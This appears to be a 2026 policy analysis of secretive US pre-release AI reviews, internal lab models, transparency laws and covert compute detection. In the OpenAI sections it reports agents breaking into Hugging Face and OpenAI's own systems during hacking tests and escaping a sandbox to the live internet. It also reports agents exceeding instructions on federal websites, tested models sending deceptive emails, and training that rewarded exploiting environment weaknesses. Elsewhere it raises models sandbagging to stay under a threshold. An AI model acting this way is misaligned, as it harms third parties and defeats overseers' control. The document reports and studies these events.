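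Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that published results help outside researchers and that CAISI had used them to show how Chinese models compared with American ones. In its reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI had also warned businesses about security weaknesses. Budd accepted the NSA's role in the new reviews but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

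The testers may have since become somewhat less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the centre CAISSI and gives it a full name that includes "Super Intelligence", so CAISI has apparently been renamed.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not want such arrangements to become the "long-term default".

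The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the public got the model the next day, 13 days after the partners did. OpenAI had announced the delay and the reason for it, but nobody published the list of partners, the rules for choosing them or the standard the model had to meet. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, put the number of approved organisations at about 100. De Mooy also said it was still undefined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it runs out.

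### A framework that officials would not show

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers had therefore expected to read. The official said being unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

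The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. The companies included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the three that had seen the draft, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Details leaked within hours. The table compares the order with what people briefed on the framework told Axios.

| Subject | Executive order | Framework, according to people briefed on it |
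|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Open models, which anyone can download | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Stage of development | Developers can ask about unfinished models | Companies should submit models as close to release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from various agencies |
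| Security | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly | Still unnamed |

If the leaked definition is accurate, the reviews could cover more than hacking, since "national security risks" could mean almost anything. The limit on employees' access is also unclear, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thinks it probably applies to the developer's own staff. If so, during the review the framework would restrict internal deployment, which many earlier proposals for AI rules ignored.

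The public, legislators, American allies and companies not invited to preview the framework were left guessing about its contents. Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Stan reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Small companies can't easily prepare for a review if only their larger competitors have read the rules.

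On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework. It also asked who was taking part and what law the reviews rested on. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group isn't seeking the classified benchmark or threshold, only the rules around them. It argues that Congress can't supervise a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify.

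In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages with almost all of the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then narrowed the request. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, they reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

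The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October, which became news in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter's index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The government withheld every record in full, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

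The government cited three exemptions for withholding the framework. The first covers properly classified information, the second covers information that another law keeps secret, and the third mainly covers privileged discussions within the government. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified, though the government may have classified some or all of it since. The third seems a poor fit for a finished document that officials had already gone through with companies. A judge may have to decide whether these two exemptions apply.

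### Whether the reviews are really voluntary

Many critics, including people who usually disagree about regulation, think the government has in effect created a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants stronger federal rules for AI, makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, used nearly the same description in *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

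Their main evidence is the order of events. Ten days after Trump signed an order that said it created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, and OpenAI made clear in its statements that it would have preferred an open launch. But it mentioned only a request, and it had other reasons to agree because it sells to the government.

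The order's text supports the administration's side. A developer that declines a review breaks no law, and as De Mooy points out, an executive order can't create penalties that Congress hasn't authorised. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the disclaimer ruled out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would have to approve each model as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that the classified benchmark would still be a foundation for one. The exemption for open models also counts against calling the system a licence, because a developer can avoid review by letting anyone download its model.

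Developers of closed models can decline to join the program, but the NSA can label their models anyway, noted Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank. Although the order attaches no penalty to the label, the government has shown that it can use other powers against a model it considers dangerous. A secret NSA finding that a model is dangerous would give it an obvious reason to use them.

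Companies may also want to take part. Just Security argues that industries often sign up to voluntary rules out of self-interest, and that Trump's order could give both companies and the White House more power. A developer could tell customers that its model had completed a government review, and smaller rivals might not be able to say the same.

No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and released a covered model anyway, which would be the best test of the system. Until one does, the system seems to work much like a licence for the few companies that make the strongest closed models, but without some of the protections that licence applicants normally get, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary* that so much discretion could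 let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic.

### Reasons for secrecy, and the British and European approaches

*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. There is a good case for classifying the benchmark, since its tasks could show attackers which kinds of hacking a model can do well. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model on them, perhaps to do badly and stay below the threshold, which would make the score a poor measure of the model's real ability.

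These reasons apply to the test questions much more than to the rules. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that some details should stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. De Mooy gives the example of export controls. For decades, the government has published the encryption key length or computing performance above which a product needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Companies can therefore work out what they must do without learning how the government would attack their products.

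An equivalent line for AI is harder to draw. The usual proposal is a threshold for the computing used in training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. An earlier US threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. But De Mooy concedes that developers can stay just under such a number, more efficient training makes it outdated, and cheap additional training can change what a model can do. A published list of abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, would be less precise but closer to what worries the government. Attackers would learn almost nothing new from it, because Anthropic has already announced that Mythos has this ability.

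Another possibility is that the framework contains very little. A Semafor columnist argued that the government wasn't hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The framework is seven pages long, which fits that view. If the columnist is right, publishing it would somewhat embarrass the government but do little harm to security.

Britain tests some of the same models and tells the public more. Its AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so, like CAISI, it relies on developers' agreement. It still published its results for Mythos Preview, and it reported that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters, so the report also reflected badly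 on its own precautions. Publishing results like these warns the public without revealing the test questions, which weakens the case for stopping CAISI's reports altogether.

The European Union relies on a law, the AI Act of 2024, which requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to such a model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, but it also protects trade secrets, so much of what developers tell the AI Office stays confidential. The main difference from the American system is that the threshold, the AI Office's powers and the penalties are public.

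### Access for testing and access for use

Under the order, the NSA judges how dangerous new models are, and it also wants to use them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models". He did not name any companies or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model's security.

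Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate directive on the use of AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that wanted AI for surveillance would get far more from this directive than from the reviews. Sorting a population's messages requires running a model for months on large amounts of data, while a review lasts up to 30 days and reportedly takes place in a secure environment that logs who uses the model.

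The two kinds of access are harder to separate in hacking tests. To find out whether a model can break into a system, testers have to let it try, and if it succeeds, they may learn of a flaw nobody else knows about. The NSA could report the flaw so that the software's maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign networks. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of such flaws, but the order doesn't require the NSA to hand over everything it learns during a review. The framework's rules on use may deal with this.

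Kosiba said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Section 3 adds no safeguards for surveillance, so the main ones are those checks and the law.

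## OpenAI's unreleased research models

Officials who review a new model see it shortly before release, when the developer's staff may already have worked with it for months. In 2026 OpenAI had at least one strong research model that nobody outside the company could use. The public heard about such models partly because OpenAI announced what one had achieved, and partly because other organisations noticed things the models did.

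Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when some staff used the model for long tasks, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The public learned of the suspension several weeks after it had ended.

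One of the failures made some of the model's research public. OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public programming contest only on the company's internal chat system, but the model also followed the contest's instructions and posted them on a public page. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record entries credited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

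### The summer incidents

In July, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only, and that the research model was mainly responsible.

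The break-in at Hugging Face happened over the weekend of 11 July, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026). Hugging Face reported it about a week before OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had caused it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to its long-running model. The post did not mention Hugging Face. A day later, OpenAI admitted the break-in. Both statements can be true, because the post was about staff using one model and the break-in happened during testing. But anyone who read only the post would have thought that OpenAI had better control of its internal models than it did.

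OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, revealed that staff had missed earlier warnings. In May a team noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. The report also described how agents had broken into part of OpenAI's systems.

| What happened | When | When OpenAI described it publicly |
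|---|---|---|
| Staff let a test continue after an alarm | 27 June | 26 August |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | About 11 July | 21 July |
| Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 26 August |
| An agent in training reached the internet | 20 September | By 27 September |

OpenAI's August report was unusually frank, but the company was under pressure to explain itself. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week. Without an outside victim, OpenAI could have kept the missed warnings to itself for longer. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

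### The pauses and the November account

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's investigation found that this process had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, so the pause addressed a plausible cause of the trouble.

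In the next incident, on 20 September, an agent got past restrictions meant to limit it to a stored copy of the web and reached a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until 1 October.

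*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider halt came hours after another disclosure on 25 September, that OpenAI was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. One agent had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an outside evaluator, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Late that month, OpenAI dropped a planned model release over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026).

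OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. Some of these specific commitments directly address the September failure. But OpenAI chose what to measure and report, and its earlier safety case rested on an assumption that proved wrong.

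### The pretraining record

Four days later OpenAI published something that laboratories usually keep private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen:

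loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the reported scores: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

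METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated how fast the loss had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of released models, joined at the date that best matches the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would need about five or six months to reach that range at the new rate and roughly three years at the old one.

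The sevenfold figure is so high partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Even so, the new rate is fast, since it would repeat the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in about six months.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The test set was small, and after GPT-4 OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the score. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could make a large advance that these measurements would not show.

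Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores would help competitors judge where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures mattered more. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) called the release "great and rare transparency". Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, although *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) warned that using loss to set limits on development has drawbacks.

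### What outsiders had worked out

Before November, outsiders mostly had to infer progress from released models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combined many test results into one index and found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The blogger nostalgebraist later argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress had sped up similarly in late 2025, and that anyone could see this in the scores of its public models.

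Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In November, OpenAI published its own measures in *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how much its researchers use agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run.

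In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argued that the loss record should not have been very surprising to people who follow the industry, because they knew that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this view, OpenAI fixed an old problem, applied the improvements its staff had saved up and then used computing power it already had. That explanation fits the long flat stretch in the record better than a sudden takeover of research by AI, though AI may have contributed. But outsiders could not have calculated the sevenfold figure without OpenAI's data.

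The record also showed an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, OpenAI's best released model. So the public knew that OpenAI had a stronger model, at least at predicting text, and roughly how much stronger it was.

### How far internal models run ahead

A laboratory always has a model before its customers do, and the length of the delay is sometimes known. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. The delay for GPT-6 Astra is harder to determine. OpenAI was testing a model from the same family on 19 July and was still delaying Astra's release on 26 August. It had launched Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned the launch.

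| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| OpenAI's long-running research model | By about 20 May 2026 | None by 20 July | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra's family | By 19 July 2026 | Between 26 August and 11 September | At least 38 days |

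The gap in ability between internal and public models can be smaller than the gap in time suggests. METR examined some of Anthropic's internal models but could publish little of the data. Using METR's chart, dprkay (2026) estimated in *dprkay's Shortform* that two internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public versions of what seemed to be the same models. Anthropic's scores were rising by 29 points a year, so this lead equaled about three weeks of progress. At that rate, scores would rise about eight points in the 105 days between Mythos's first internal use and the public release. The estimate depends on dprkay's guess about which internal and public versions are the same model, and the chart could not include any model that Anthropic had not shown METR.

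The known gaps are weeks or months, but they come from models that companies eventually released or announced. A model that a company never mentioned could have a longer gap.

### What companies must report

Federal reviews of new models are voluntary, but some state and European laws require companies to report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals most directly with internal deployment. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

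They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state's public records law exempts these summaries, so journalists can't use it to obtain them.

| Rules | In force | Main duty | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework covering internal use, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | The public sees the framework; state officials see the rest |
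| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; state officials see incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | Auditors see the evidence |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 | Reports on the risks of the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office sees the full reports |

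The Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a reader of the published framework, an auditor can compare a company's account with its records. But the audits won't begin until 2028, and a company could make a lot of progress before then.

SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap. It covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company might reasonably conclude that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, even though the public learned more about OpenAI's internal models from it than it would from most reports.

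The European code has similar limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those in the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise them if later training changes what a model can do. But the duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts a model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights in the EU. A research model could meet those conditions for a long time.

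Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. The Act's list of recipients doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. The Act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

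### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

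The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had told people about the dismissals was discouraging staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that shows an evaluator confidential data needs rules about what its staff may share, and a researcher whose job includes talking to the evaluator could still break them. The company could also enforce those rules more strictly against its critics. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to judge. If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 might not have protected those conversations, because METR is not a government body.

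Whatever the reason, other employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and some will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders. But OpenAI could not keep the dispute private, and the researchers publicly contradicted its account.

### Could a company hide a rapid advance?

If AI can do most of a laboratory's research, the laboratory might improve its models very quickly without telling anyone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that internal deployment could let a company accumulate power without outsiders noticing. Such a company would need fewer people, and the AI systems doing the work don't resign or call journalists. It would also have reasons to keep quiet, since rivals could copy its methods and the government might take control of the company or its models.

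A small group could probably keep a model's abilities secret for a while. OpenAI let only some staff use its long-running model, and the public learned about the suspension only after it ended. But running a large model involves engineers, security staff and people who respond to alarms, any of whom could reveal that it exists.

Events in 2026 weakened the claim that AI workers don't leak. OpenAI's models posted research on a public page, broke into another company and republished government information, all without intending to expose OpenAI. A company that trains its models offline and monitors them closely will have fewer such accidents. These precautions make the models safer, but they also remove one of the ways outsiders have learned about them.

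Fear of rivals encourages secrecy, as Pachocki's hesitation about publishing shows, but it didn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing their loss curves. The effect of fear of the government is harder to judge. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June gave every developer a reason to be cautious about revealing a powerful model. In September, however, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, which suggests they weren't trying to avoid official attention.

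The best objection is that a hidden model earns nothing from customers. By September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reports. A company with customers waiting gives up a lot of money by holding back its best model. But serving customers uses scarce computing power, so a company that holds back a model has more chips for research. It might accept the loss for a few months if it expected a large enough advance.

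The need to attract investors and researchers is a weaker obstacle to secrecy. A company can show investors results in confidence, though each person it tells makes a leak more likely. It needs a reputation for doing the best work to attract researchers, which helps explain why a laboratory would announce a mathematical result from a model it had no immediate plans to release. The announcement can still leave out how quickly the model is improving.

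Competition limits how long a secret advance stays valuable. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own in late 2025. If rivals usually find similar methods within a year or so, a company gains little by hiding an ordinary lead for longer than that. That would change if AI research became so fast that a lead of a few months was decisive.

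Whistleblowers might expose a company's secret, but the public cannot rely on them to do so. The October dispute showed that employees will contradict their employer openly, and that doing so may be easier after they have lost their jobs. Staff might also fail to recognise a rapid advance while it was happening, because each team sees only part of the work.

OpenAI's record gives a rough idea of how much a company can conceal. Its pretraining began to improve much faster in about February, but it didn't publish the figures until late November. In between, it sold models that benefited from the improvement, so customers could see the results without knowing how fast pretraining was improving. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) calls for companies to publish data on how much their training methods improve, so that outsiders can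 judge whether a much faster advance is coming. No law that covers OpenAI requires it to publish such data or its pretraining loss, so it could stop publishing at any time.

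## Whether a state could train a leading model in secret

OpenAI could keep its research models to itself because it already had the chips, buildings and staff, and it didn't have to explain what each machine was doing. A government that wanted to train a leading model would first have to acquire all of these, and outsiders follow the AI chip trade and data centre construction quite closely. Whether they would notice the project depends mainly on its size.

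### What a hidden site could train

Researchers measure computing sites in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that most leading developers seem to train with 8-bit numbers. The size of a training run is:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

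Chips don't reach their peak speed in training, so this calculation assumes they run at 40% of their peak for 16-bit numbers. Running for 100 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents would do 10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Much of the research on hidden sites was done to find out whether a country could cheat on a future AI treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows more for networking and other equipment, and estimates about 150 MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses both rates, along with Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost, $30 billion per gigawatt.

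| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days, 16-bit | FLOP in 100 days, 8-bit | Power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 10–15 MW | $0.3–0.45 billion |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 100–150 MW | $3–4.5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 1,000–1,500 MW | $30–45 billion |

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There is little public data on the largest runs since then. If they kept growing about fivefold a year, as they have on average since 2020, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, a million H100-equivalents could do that in 37 days. A hundred thousand could do it in a year, but by then the record would probably have grown fivefold again. A site with 10,000 would need ten years.

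A much smaller run can still produce a good model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could supply in about 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4, the larger model, markedly better than GPT-5.

Besides the final training run, companies use a great deal of computing power on experiments to find out which methods are worth using at full scale. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perhaps copy someone else's method, but it would struggle to find a better one.

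### Chips without a known owner

No state could easily make the chips in secret. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. A secret project would therefore have to buy, divert or steal its chips.

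Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them (apparently counted in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for its totals). Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

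The limit is very rough. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the organisation found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents. That error was as large as the whole hidden cluster the data are supposed to rule out. Ownership data also don't show where a chip is or what it is being used for.

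Smugglers can move large numbers of chips beyond official control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In another, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. There is also a gap in customs records, where China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

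These cases can support either side. Prosecutors, reporters and statisticians detected much of an illegal trade that its participants wanted to hide. But the estimate assumes that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling has been discovered, and if the share is near 10%, a government could well collect 100,000 H100-equivalents unnoticed. Many of the known sales were for hundreds or a few thousand chips, which suggests many separate buyers rather than one secret laboratory.

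China and the United States are the two most likely countries, and China has far less computing power to spare. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including capacity it rents abroad. A secret site with 100,000 would take about 4% of that. One with a million would take more than a third, and Chinese AI companies would surely feel the loss. China's own production wouldn't help much. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Its government could legally buy 100,000 H100-equivalents and would only need the suppliers to keep quiet.

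### Buildings and electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence on satellite detection comes mainly from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to measure how well the program works on small buildings. A program that spots half of all small buildings would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Even if the program found every large site, it might still miss others like them. With 20 large sites, for example, a program that misses one in seven would have about a 5% chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW line rests on this single analysis.

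Cooling is a better reason for drawing the line there. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but needs a large chiller plant or an array of cooling towers to remove the heat. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a small building with so much cooling equipment looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

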